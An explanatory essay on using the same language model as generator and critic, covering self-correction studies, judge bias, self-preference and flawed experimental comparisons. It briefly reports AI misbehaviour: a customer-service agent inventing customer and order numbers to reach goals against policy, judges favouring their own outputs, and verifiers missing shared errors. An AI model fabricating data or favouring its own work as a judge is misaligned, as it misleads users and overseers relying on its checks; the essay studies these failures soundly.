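# Using the same AI model as generator and critic: experimental control or shared bias

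## Generators, critics and what it means for them to be the same model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question or an instruction, it produces an answer a fragment at a time. People use these models to write code, proofs, summaries and letters, and increasingly to check such writing. The model that produces the output is the *generator*, and the model that assesses it is the *critic*. In many experiments and products, the same model does both.

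Researchers disagree about whether the same model should fill both roles. Some argue that keeping the model fixed means any difference in the results must come from the prompts or rules. Others argue that the critic shares the generator's errors and preferences, so it misses mistakes and gives scores that are too high.

### Weights, prompts, contexts and families

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that its developer sets by training. They don't change between conversations. Apart from some randomness in word choice, everything else that shapes an answer reaches the model as text. The *prompt* is the instruction written for the task. The *context* is all the text available to the model when it answers, which includes the prompt and anything earlier in the conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the context holds every message, every file the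 model has read and the output of every command. Anthropic warns in its user guide that a single debugging session can fill it with tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A new conversation starts with none of this text, and the weights hold no record of the old one.

A *model family* is one developer's line of related models, such as the versions and sizes of GPT. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that members of a family typically share a basic architecture and have heavily overlapping training data, and they expect the members' preferences to be correlated as a result.

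A critic's verdict can depend on its prompt as well as its model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a test in which two models each judged ten questions under two prompts that differed in wording but not in meaning. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict stayed the same on eight of the ten, GPT-4.1-mini's on seven. Ten questions is very few, but the test suggests a sensible definition of a judge as a model together with its prompt. So a generator is a model under a given prompt that produces the output, and a critic is one that assesses it. A critic that scores or ranks is a *judge*, one that rules on correctness is a *verifier*, and one that lists or fixes defects is a *reviewer*.

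### A loop of three calls

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the arrangement its plainest form. Suppose a user wants a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. In the first call, the model receives the request and a prompt for writing code, and it returns a program that steps through the numbers and adds them one at a time. That works, but slowly. In a second call the same model receives the request, the program and a prompt that asks for feedback, and it replies that the code uses brute force and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. A third call adds this comment to the input, along with a prompt for revising, and returns a one-line program that uses the formula. With M for the model, the loop is:

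```
draft    = M(drafting prompt + request)
critique = M(critic's prompt + request + draft)
revision = M(revising prompt + request + draft + critique)
```

Criticism and revision can then repeat; Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four rounds. M is the same in all three lines, and only the text in the brackets changes. The middle line leaves out the drafting prompt, so the critic has the generator's weights but not its instructions.

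The idea is slightly older than this. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained single models to answer questions about a text, criticise the answers and revise them (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, the task is to identify the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve. The first answer describes a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer places the kingdom inside Minecraft.

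Saunders and colleagues trained the two roles together so that neither would be more capable than the other. They expected the critic to "know" about any mistake that the answering model "knew" about. They acknowledged that a model that understood a flaw might have avoided it in the first place, but replied that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, much as checking a solution is easier than finding one. People who saw the model's critiques found 45% of the flaws that other people had planted in deliberately misleading answers, compared with 27% without the critiques. Larger models also criticised their own answers better than smaller ones did. However, the models' ability to explain a flaw showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to tell that an answer was flawed.

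Self-Refine dropped the special training and relied on prompts alone. There was less evidence that this works than its popularity suggested. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no study in which feedback from a prompted model without special training reliably produced self-correction on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers break into separate parts.

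The generator-critic loop is now a standard design in mathematics. Aletheia, a Google research agent, uses a version of the Gemini Deep Think model as generator, verifier and reviser. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits it with solving six of the ten research problems in the FirstProof benchmark. *Turing Agent* (2026) lists several other mathematical agents that draft, criticise and revise in the same way.

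### Four degrees of sameness

"The same model" can describe quite different arrangements. It helps to ask which weights the critic runs on and what text it starts from.

| Degree | Critic's weights | What the critic starts from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | Identical to the generator's | Everything that led to the output | A user asks the model whether it missed anything |
| Same weights, fresh session | Identical | The output, sometimes with the request | The feedback call in Self-Refine |
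| Same family | Different, from the same developer's line | Usually as in a fresh session | Claude Opus 4 writes, Claude Sonnet 4 scores |
| Different family | From another line | Usually as in a fresh session | Claude writes, GPT reviews |

The top row and the next one use the same weights. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) defines a fresh-session review as one in which the model gets only the finished piece and a standard review prompt, without the conversation, the intermediate reasoning or the original instructions. Song compares this to an editor who did not draft the manuscript. Course slides from UT Austin describe the same choice in programming, where a user can ask the assistant to review the change it has just made, or save the change to a file and have a new session read it. The slides caution that "the new context is not automatically smarter".

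An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe running into both problems while building a system that writes mathematical proofs. When one session both proved and verified, it tended to accept its own arguments, which they call context contamination. Moving the verifier to a separate call on the same model stopped the contamination, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws, which they attributed to reasoning habits it shared with the prover. These are developers' impressions from early attempts, reported without error rates. They do show why it is useful to keep the top two rows of the table separate, since a team that has fixed one problem may still have the other.

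The table is a simplification, because weights and context can vary separately. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) treats them as two dimensions of independence. A quiz in UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* includes a case where the reviewer comes from a different model family but starts with the generator's full context. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has changed some code, and the user gives its full transcript to Claude and asks whether Claude agrees with the diagnosis.

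Models from different families can also be related. Li and colleagues describe an "inheritance" relation, in which a developer builds one model by further training another, or by training on the other's outputs. The two models can come from different companies, and outsiders may not know they are related because developers seldom disclose their training data.

Everyday usage blurs most of these distinctions. In Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a comment in the sample code recommends evaluating with a different model from the one that generated the answer, but the call directly below it goes to Claude Opus 5, which also wrote the answer. An older Japanese edition of the page, *強力な実証的評価を作成する*, has the same comment, and its code uses Claude Opus 4 to write and Claude Sonnet 4 to score, so another Claude model counted as "different". Anthropic's guide to Claude Code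 recommends having "a fresh model" try to refute a result, but doesn't specify whether that means new weights or only a new context.

Strictly, a *same-model* setup runs the generator and critic on identical weights and varies only the prompt and context. A *same-family* setup uses two different models from one line, while a *cross-family* setup uses models from two lines. *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, labels these relationships carefully. Its analysis of GPT-5.6-Sol as a judge separates that model's own outputs, those of its siblings GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, and all other outputs.

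### Confounds, interactions and shared errors

A *confound* is a second factor that changes along with the one being studied, so their effects can't be separated. Experiments on critics often have this problem. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code and text, then compared its own reviews of them with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. As Song points out, changing the reviewer changes the level of skill as well as the origin of the review, and the reviewers also ran under different system instructions. If GPT-5.4 finds more defects, it may be because it did not write the text or because it is a better reviewer.

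An *interaction* is an effect that belongs to a particular pairing. A piano teacher on a competition jury might mark every contestant fairly, except that she gives her own pupils an extra point. That point is an interaction because neither her average strictness nor her pupils' playing, which the other jurors also heard, explains it. *Self-preference* is this kind of interaction in a critic that gives its own output more credit than the quality warrants.

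Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how easily a confound can be mistaken for an interaction. They had judges from four model families choose between answers from those families, with no judge assessing its own text. The obvious measure of favouritism, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mostly picked up answer quality. It made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge look fair, at about minus 0.4, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues then compared the support each family's answers got from their own family's judge with the support the same answers got from the other three. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

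A *shared error* is a case in which the generator is wrong and the critic accepts the output. Authors who proofread their own text know two versions of it. Someone who believes that "accommodate" has one m will write it that way and then read straight past it. Someone who knows the spelling may still overlook a missing word, because they remember what the sentence was supposed to say. A week away from the draft helps with the missing word and does nothing for the m. Roughly speaking, the belief about spelling corresponds to the weights and the memory of the sentence to the context. (A fresh session is more drastic than a week away, since the model remembers nothing at all.)

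The Self-Refine results allow a rough count of shared errors. ChatGPT's first drafts solved about 75% of the mathematics problems, so about 25 in 100 were wrong. Madaan and colleagues report that its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of instances. If both figures cover the same problems, ChatGPT criticized at most 6 of those 25 wrong drafts and approved at least 19. These figures do not establish that the shared weights caused the missed errors, because two unrelated models can also make the same mistake on a hard problem. Only a comparison with another critic could show whether the shared weights were the cause.

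### Measuring an effect and catching errors

People use critics for two purposes, and arguments about the same-model setup often confuse the two. A researcher may want to *measure* the effect of changing a prompt or rule, which is a difference between two conditions. An engineer may want to *catch errors* before they reach a customer or a codebase, and needs to know how many wrong outputs the critic stops and how many good ones it rejects.

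Kamoi and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of self-correction experiment, and complain that some studies confuse them without noticing. An experiment that tests whether a model can improve its own answers using only its own abilities must use the same model throughout, because an outside critic might be the source of the improvement. An experiment that tests whether the final answers are better than those from other methods can use any critic.

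Practical advice on using the same model depends on the purpose. UT Austin's slides, which are about catching errors, recommend that whoever built a change should not also give the final verdict on it. The AI Evals FAQ's *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (2025), written by practitioners who help companies test AI products, says using the same model is "usually fine". This refers to a judge that has a narrow yes-or-no task and that the team has already checked against human labels set aside for this. The FAQ suggests trying another model only if the judge's agreement with those labels is poor.

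### A team with a choice to make

Suppose a team runs an assistant that answers customers' questions from a company handbook. The generator is model M, and the team has two candidate prompts for it. Prompt A requires it to answer from the handbook, and prompt B also requires it to quote the passage it relies on. The team also has two candidate rule lists for the critic. Rule list 1 requires the critic to reject any answer that contradicts the handbook, and rule list 2 also requires it to check each date and amount individually. The critic can be M itself in a fresh session, a sibling M′ from the same developer, or a model N from another company.

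To compare the prompts, the team gives the generator the same questions under A and under B, has one critic with one rule list assess both sets of answers, and measures the gap between the two pass rates. To compare the rule lists, it runs the critic twice on a single set of answers, once with each list. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a real experiment of the second kind. On samples of 200 test questions, the generated answers stayed byte-identical while the worked examples in the judge's prompt changed, so any change in a verdict had to come from those examples. Two people also labelled the answers without seeing the judge's decisions. The team would need labels like these, since a stricter rule list will reject more answers whether or not they are wrong.

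After the comparisons, the team deploys the winning prompt and rule list, and then uses the critic to stop wrong answers before customers read them. The team does not have to use the same critic for the tests and the live service.

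## The argument that one model in both roles isolates prompts and rules

Researchers who use one model as both generator and critic often defend the choice as an experimental control. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Models differ in ability, style and strictness.
2. If the critic is a different model from the generator, those differences enter the result.
3. If one model fills both roles, they stay fixed.
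4. Any difference that remains between two conditions is therefore due to the prompt or the rule.

The argument concerns differences between conditions, so it can hold even if the critic's scores are wrong. A critic that passes far too many answers may still show which of two prompts is better, as long as it is equally lenient with both.

However, the premises justify only keeping the critic fixed, not the usual conclusion that it should share the generator's weights. Suppose the team with the handbook assistant is comparing prompt A with prompt B. If model N from another company assesses both sets of answers, its ability and strictness are the same for both, just as M's would be. The mistake would be to let M assess one set and N the other.

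The case for the same weights is much better when the conditions differ in whether there is a critic at all. Suppose that M alone answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, that it gets 82 right after criticism from itself in a fresh session, and that it gets 90 right after criticism from N. (These numbers are invented.) Write S(M) for M's score alone and S(M, N) for its score with N as critic. Then:

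```
S(M, N) − S(M)  =  [S(M, M) − S(M)]  +  [S(M, N) − S(M, M)]
      10        =          2         +           8
```

Two of the ten extra answers come from having M review its own work, and eight come from replacing M with N as the critic. N may be more capable, or it may make different mistakes. A team that had tested only M alone and M with N would see a gain of ten and might credit all of it to a well-written critic prompt. Using M as the critic is the only fixed-critic setup that separates the effect of adding a review from the effect of adding a second model.

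Confirming that the model was fixed also takes some care. In Song's comparison of reviewers, the saved files do not record which model wrote the 30 pieces, and the name Claude Opus 4.6 appears only in the run logs. The 360 same-model reviews contain no raw model output either. Anyone who relies on the model being the same should at least save the exact version with every call.

### Can a model correct itself?

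The argument is strongest for research on self-correction, because that research is about a single model's ability. If a stronger model supplies the feedback, the improvement may come from the stronger model's ability instead. Kamoi and colleagues therefore require one model throughout, both when testing whether a model can improve its answers unaided and when testing whether it can improve them with outside information, such as the output of a code interpreter. They classify feedback from stronger models as "oracle" information, along with human feedback and the correct answers.

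For both questions, the first answer must also be the best the model can produce. The generator should therefore have any information given to the critic that it could also use. Kamoi and colleagues call it unfair to let a model search the web only when correcting, because it could have searched while writing the first answer. They accept providing a code interpreter only for correction, because it is hard to use before there is any code to run. Both setups can use the same model throughout, so using one model is not enough to make the comparison fair.

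Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already shown, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, that reported gains can be misleading even when the model is held fixed. They re-examined published methods in which a model criticises its own work or copies of one model criticise each other, and traced the gains to causes other than the criticism.

Some earlier experiments used the answer key to stop the correction loop as soon as the answer was right, which the model could not have known by itself. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, it fell to 75.1% after one round of self-correction and 74.7% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because the model often changed a correct answer to another plausible option.

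The number of calls also differed. A debate between three copies of GPT-3.5 used nine responses and solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote over nine independent answers solved 88.2%, so the debate's gain over a single answer is no reason to credit the criticism.

The third cause, and the most awkward for anyone who wants to isolate a prompt's effect, is a feedback prompt that explains the task more fully than the drafting prompt does. Self-Refine, which uses a loop of drafting, feedback and revision, had reported a large gain on a writing task with set constraints. When Huang and colleagues reran it with the original prompts, which had this flaw, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a better drafting prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The original gain was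 "due to the prompt", but it came from task information that belonged in the drafting prompt and had little to do with criticism.

So in a fair test of self-correction, the model doesn't see the answer key, the comparison method uses as many calls, and the generator's prompt is written with as much effort as the critic's. The handbook team could easily fail to meet the last condition. If rule list 2, which tells the critic to check every date and amount, reduces errors, the team should test whether the same instruction in the generator's prompt would have worked as well.

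Both papers' findings about models are now out of date. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and the survey by Kamoi and colleagues is only slightly more recent. In early 2025, *Critique Fine-Tuning* credited OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with reviving self-correction. The rules for a fair comparison still hold because they don't depend on how capable the models are.

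However, a critic can contribute skill at criticism that a generally more capable model lacks. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a critic trained for the job produced better results in programming than self-critique or stronger models used as critics. On a hard programming benchmark, the trained critic raised the share of problems solved by up to 106.1% in relative terms when paired with its own base model, and by up to 23.5% when paired with a stronger generator. A team that picks a weaker critic from another company therefore has not ruled out borrowed ability.

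*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both papers for the claim that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots. This may well be true, but the experiments of Huang and colleagues described above are weak evidence for it because they used one model throughout. They show that the critic was poor, but not that a different critic of equal ability would have been better.

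### Keeping "architectural variation" out

Several recent experiments outside self-correction use one model for the same reason. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) studied whether an AI shopping assistant reveals how much its customer would pay. A buyer agent discussed headphones with a seller agent, and a third agent read the conversation and estimated the customer's maximum price. The third agent's role is roughly that of a critic, although it estimates a number instead of judging quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled all the roles "to keep architectural variation out of the comparison".

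Alavi and Nozari compared two ways of instructing the buyer, running 720 conversations with target prices from $50 to $500. Some buyers received a description of the customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget, with no dollar figure. Others received a figure and an order to keep it secret. For every $100 increase in the target, the estimate rose by about $100 with the descriptions but only $21 with the secret budgets.

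The model was the same in both conditions, so it is reasonable to attribute the gap to the instructions, though any fixed reader would have provided that control. The near-perfect recovery of the price is harder to generalise, because the same model turned "graduate student" into talk of battery life and value and then turned that talk back into dollars. Alavi and Nozari found that the effect largely remained when they removed financial language from the descriptions and, in a separate check, personal details from the transcripts, but they kept the same model as the reader in both checks.

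Alavi and Nozari defend using only one model by appealing to theory. According to the accounts they cite, all models trained on dialogue play the characters they are given, so the effect should not be specific to Haiku. That is a good reason to expect buyers played by other models to behave in character, but it does not show how accurately a seller's model from another company could put a price on what the buyer says, which is the result a customer would worry about. Alavi and Nozari themselves call replication with other models a natural extension.

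Such a check can be simple. In the main analysis of *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), a study of how models review scientific papers, Gemma3-27B both wrote the reviews and classified their points. The robustness check added Qwen3-32B and covered all four pairings of writer and classifier to test whether the results depended on the choice of model for either role.

### A repeat with mixed models

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents discuss a research topic and write a proposal, then measured how varied the proposals were. The main analyses used DeepSeek-V3 for every agent "to isolate the effects of interaction and structure". These agents are discussants more than generators and critics, but the same reasoning applies. If every agent uses the same model, a difference between groups should come from the roles and rules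 of discussion. Chen, Tong and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other models, and the result gives reason for caution.

In the repeat, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each took one seat. The scores below are Vendi scores, which estimate the number of distinct ideas in a set of proposals. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if mixing the models had no effect.

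| Group | DeepSeek-V3 only | Three models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts from different fields | 2.197 | 2.943 | +34.0% (p = 0.0003) |
| A senior leader with two collaborators | 2.285 | 2.619 | +14.6% (p = 0.071) |
| First-year PhD students as equals | 2.755 | 2.641 | −4.1% (p = 0.627) |

With one model, the experts produced the least varied proposals and the students produced the most varied. With three models, the experts' proposals were the most varied, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.273). In the main text, Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as robust to mixing models, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

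The repeat used only five of the original's twenty topics, with 25 discussions per topic, so it can't establish that the groups are equally diverse. The bottom row also seems to conflict with a larger run, in which Chen and colleagues tested the mixed-model students on all twenty topics with 50 discussions each. Those students scored 3.402, about 24% above the single-model students, and did better on 19 of the 20 topics. The apparent lack of benefit in the table may therefore be an accident of the smaller run.

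I still take the reversal seriously as a sign of what a one-model experiment can miss. The original design isolated the effect of structure for groups made entirely of DeepSeek-V3, but it couldn't show whether that effect depended on the model, because the model never varied.

### Changing only the written rules

The argument seems most natural when a study tests written rules. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents that handle airline and retail customers. In one version, the model planned, acted and then verified each action before it took effect. Another version differed only in adding the company's policy rules to the verifier's prompt. The same model filled all the roles in each run, "to isolate architectural effects from model heterogeneity", and the researchers repeated everything with a second model. A fixed script checked for policy violations, so the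 measurement did not depend on the verifier's judgments.

Adding the rules made almost no difference to the share of tasks that the agents completed without breaking policy:

| Model and domain | Verifier without rules | Verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.4% | 2.9% |

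This is about as clean as comparisons of two prompts get, but the explanation for the results is less clear. Sah and colleagues mostly blame the actor, which seldom found a permitted alternative after a rejection, and they report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions. Other figures in the paper fit this explanation poorly. With the rules in place, GPT-OSS-20B still reached the goal in about 21% of retail tasks by breaking policy, mostly by making up customer or order numbers, yet the researchers report only three rejections on safety grounds in retail. Perhaps the verifier accepted the made-up numbers. To find out, one would want to improve the verifier without changing the actor, but using one model in both roles rules that out.

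In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's list with a selection of articles from the French penal code. The experiment used 1,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and three models, each of which answered, criticised and revised under both sets of rules. GPT-5 judged 14.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's revised answers still harmful under the principles and 3.6% under the penal code. The figures were 29.5% and 21.8% for Mistral 7B, and 14.9% and 5.0% for a Qwen model.

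The two versions differed in more than their rulebooks, so the gap between them doesn't show that the law makes a better one. The principles came with worked examples and four rounds of criticism, while the penal code came with no examples and one round. In the legal version, a classifier first picked out the relevant articles, and the revision instructions also required empathy and prohibited harmful content even in fiction. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and keeping the model the same does not separate their effects.

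Delage and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main judge because it had no part in producing the answers, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did, only as a second opinion. Both judges favoured the penal code for all three models. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a similar division, in which Qwen3-8B served as critic and reviser while two larger models from other developers scored the same 800 results. The isolation argument seems to me to justify using the same model as the critic, which is part of what the experiment tests, but not as the judge of whether the system worked.

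Studying the rules can also be a reason to vary the model. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a team tests written definitions for sorting conversations. The team gives the definitions to models from several vendors and looks for disagreements. The paper argues that models from one family share biases, so "their agreement does not signal that the constitution is unambiguous".

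The handbook team could run into this with its first rule, to reject any answer that contradicts the handbook. The rule doesn't specify whether an answer contradicts the handbook if it states the general policy correctly but omits an exception. If M doesn't treat the omission as a contradiction, it may leave out exceptions as generator and accept their omission as critic. The team would see consistent verdicts and believe that its rule was clear. A model that applied the rule differently would reveal the ambiguity in a few minutes.

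### Does a new prompt make a new critic?

Defenders of the argument also assume, usually without saying so, that giving the same model a critic's prompt produces a critic distinct enough to be worth studying.

Prompts change a critic's behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested three feedback prompts on Llama-2, which had solved 62.0% of a sample of mathematics problems at its first attempt. After one round of self-correction, its accuracy fell to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, depending on the prompt. None of the prompts improved GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy either, though its losses were smaller.

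In a more recent test, *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a critic to recognise which of two answers about an image people prefer. The critic makes a judgement, the generator comments on the reasoning, and the critic judges again. The two are normally separately trained copies of the same starting model. For comparison, the researchers also trained a version that used one set of weights for both roles and switched between them according to the prompt.

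In the single-model version, the exchange with the generator slightly lowered the accuracy of the critic's judgements, from 65.96% to 62.91%. These are diagnostics from the training data over the later part of training, so they don't measure accuracy on new examples, and the gap varied over shorter stretches. The separately trained critic also became less accurate after receiving the generator's comments, so the drop is poor evidence against sharing weights.

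The effect on the generator's answers is better evidence. Averaged over eight measures, the single model improved on its starting point by 0.42 points, while the separate copies improved by 2.43. The differences were smaller on held-out preference tests, where the critics scored 74.80% and 76.92% and the two generators' scores were almost equal. Zou and colleagues conclude that separate training lets the roles specialise. This is plausible, but the two-model version also had twice as many weights to train, and the paper lists only one random seed.

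A finding of no difference is hard to interpret if a prompt can fail to produce a competent critic. Suppose the handbook team tries both rule lists with M as critic and gets the same error rate. The longer list may be useless, or M may be unable to carry out the extra checks. The results of Sah and colleagues have the same ambiguity, and repeating the test with a second small model only partly removes it. A clear difference between the lists would be more informative, because the text must have changed how M judged.

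## When a critic's bias cancels out of a comparison and when it does not

Keeping the critic fixed rules out one explanation for a difference between two prompts, namely that different critics assessed them. It doesn't follow that the critic's bias has dropped out of the result. Suppose the handbook team's critic scores each set of answers out of 100. The score under a prompt p is the quality of the answers plus the critic's bias towards them, so the difference between prompts A and B is:

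```
score(p)            = quality(p) + bias(p)
score(B) − score(A) = [quality(B) − quality(A)] + [bias(B) − bias(A)]
```

The last bracket is zero only if the critic overrates both sets of answers by the same amount. A fixed critic doesn't guarantee this, because its bias also depends on the text it reads, and the text is what a new prompt changes. Some invented scores:

| Under prompt B | Score for A | Score for B | Reported change | True change |
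|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias stays the same | 60 + 5 = 65 | 62 + 5 = 67 | +2 | +2 |
| Bias grows | 60 + 5 = 65 | 62 + 9 = 71 | +6 | +2 |
| Bias grows and quality falls | 60 + 5 = 65 | 58 + 9 = 67 | +2 | −2 |

In the top row, the critic scores both prompts wrongly, but the comparison is still right. In the middle row, the growing bias triples the measured gain. The bottom row is worrying because the team sees the same scores as in the top row, 65 and 67, but would be switching to a prompt that gives worse answers.

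This could easily happen with prompt B, which requires the assistant to quote the handbook. A critic that gives credit for quotations without checking whether they support the answer will score B more leniently than A.

### Critics that only pass or fail

Many critics return a verdict instead of a score, and their bias has an exact form. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives it for any scorer with two possible labels. In the handbook team's terms, it is:

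```
bias = (share of answers that are wrong) × (rate at which the critic passes wrong answers)
     − (share of answers that are right) × (rate at which the critic rejects right answers)
```

A critic's bias can differ between two prompts even when its error rates are the same under both, because the better prompt produces fewer wrong answers for it to pass and more right ones for it to reject. Suppose the critic passes 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 60 of 100 answers are right under prompt A and 70 under prompt B, it passes 62 and 69. The team sees a gain of seven points instead of ten.

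This kind of error is fairly harmless. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a judge with equal error rates in both conditions only rescales the difference between them. The scaling factor is the share of right answers the judge passes plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one, which in this example is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A better prompt still looks better as long as this factor is above zero. A team that only wants to know which prompt is better therefore doesn't need the bias to cancel exactly, provided that the critic has the same error rates on both sets of answers.

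Small differences in the judge's accuracy between versions can do much more damage. In a calculation by Schultzberg, a judge passes 90% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, and a product change raises the share of right answers by two points, to 65%. If the judge is just three points less likely to recognise a right answer from the new version, the measured pass rate falls by a quarter of a point. The judge's usual errors shrink the true gain to (0.90 − 0.05) × 2 = 1.7 points, and the additional missed right answers subtract 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. Testing more questions would only make the team more certain of the wrong result.

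In a real example from Crayton, six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and then received a follow-up. One follow-up neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while another expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. An automatic scorer counted the answers that made unsupported claims, using fixed rules and a DeepSeek model for unclear cases. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher after the confident follow-up than after the neutral one. When Mistral Large 3 labelled the same answers, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been zero. A second model's labels also gave a difference of 2.3 points.

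The scorer had agreed with the Mistral labels on 92% of a separate balanced sample, which most teams would find reassuring. Two other comparisons between follow-ups kept their direction when Mistral relabelled them. The reference labels came from models, not people, so they may be wrong too. Still, the scorer was the same in both conditions and DeepSeek was not among the six models tested, so even using a fixed critic from another family does not guarantee that its bias cancels out.

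### Length, style and the top of the scale

The best-known way for a prompt to change a critic's bias is by changing the length of the answers. The benchmark AlpacaEval has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) also tested it as the generator. Its win rate was 50% with its usual prompt, 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers, and 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. The same model filled every role, as the isolation argument recommends, yet the win rate differed by 41 points between the concise and detailed prompts.

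Some of that could be real, since a short answer may leave out something useful. Dubois and colleagues used a regression to estimate what the win rates would have been if both answers were equally long, and got 41.9% for the concise prompt and 51.6% for the detailed one. By that estimate, nearly all the benefit of asking for detail came from length, though the regression also removes credit for some of the useful content in longer answers. Newer judges are much less biased towards padding, but the bias has not disappeared. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the bias towards answers with harmless filler text at 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax models.

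A critic from any model family could favour longer outputs. Style matters more when the critic shares the generator's weights, because a critic may favour wording like its own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing words with synonyms could reduce this favouritism. A new generator prompt that imposes a house style might accidentally reduce it too, which would make the prompt look worse than it is.

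Sometimes the bias mostly cancels. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, built a system that searches for good prompts, using one Llama 3.3 model to write the candidate prompts, choose between their outputs and give the final scores. On one question-answering task, prompts from the new system averaged 4.68 out of 5 and those from a rival method 4.50, a lead of 0.18. To check whether this lead came from Llama's bias, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from each method and had judges from other model families score the same stored outputs. The new system still led, by 0.12 under Mistral-Large, 0.19 under GPT-4o, 0.20 under Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 under Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

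The Llama judge picked the right winner, but it favored the new system's prompts more than any other judge did. The size of the lead is less certain, because it halved under one of the other judges. These judges could also compare each output with a reference answer, so they had less room for taste than the handbook team's critic would have.

A score ceiling keeps the bias from cancelling even when the critic would inflate both prompts' scores equally. Suppose prompt A's answers deserve 90 and prompt B's deserve 96, and the critic would add eight points to each. A gets 98. B should get 104, but the scale stops at 100, so the measured gain is two points instead of six.

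Judges' scores do cluster near the top of the scale. On three public summarisation benchmarks, *Preserving What Matters* (2026) reports average scores for avoiding made-up content of at least 9.972 out of 10 for every model. This can happen for two reasons, which need different responses. The texts can be too good to test the judges, as in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), where every judge's average fell and its scores spread out when the judges scored real system outputs instead of reference texts. The clustering can also come from the judges themselves, as in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), where Qwen3 judges bunched their scores near 10 while GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale for the same mathematical solutions.

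Scores can also bunch together well below the maximum. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The models, reading only the text, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. If the human scores are roughly right, the models overrated the weak papers by about 3.7 points and the strong ones by about 0.3, which removed nearly all of the real difference between them.

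### Comparing rules for the critic

When a team compares two rule lists for the critic on the same set of answers, the quality of the answers is fixed, so the whole difference in scores is a difference in bias. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) uses this design to test how the choice of scale affects scores. GPT-5-mini scores its own unchanged answers on thirteen numerical scales.

Suppose the team plants 100 errors in a set of handbook answers to compare the accuracy of two rule lists, and M can't detect 40 of those errors under any rules. M catches 30 errors with list 1 and 45 with list 2. If both lists reject equally few good answers, list 2 is better for M. The team then adds a rule to list 2 aimed at the other 40 errors, perhaps to check whether an exception for part-time staff applies. M still catches 45, so the rule looks worthless, but N might have caught 20 more with it.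 The team would probably conclude that the rule doesn't help any critic, although the test only shows that it doesn't help M.

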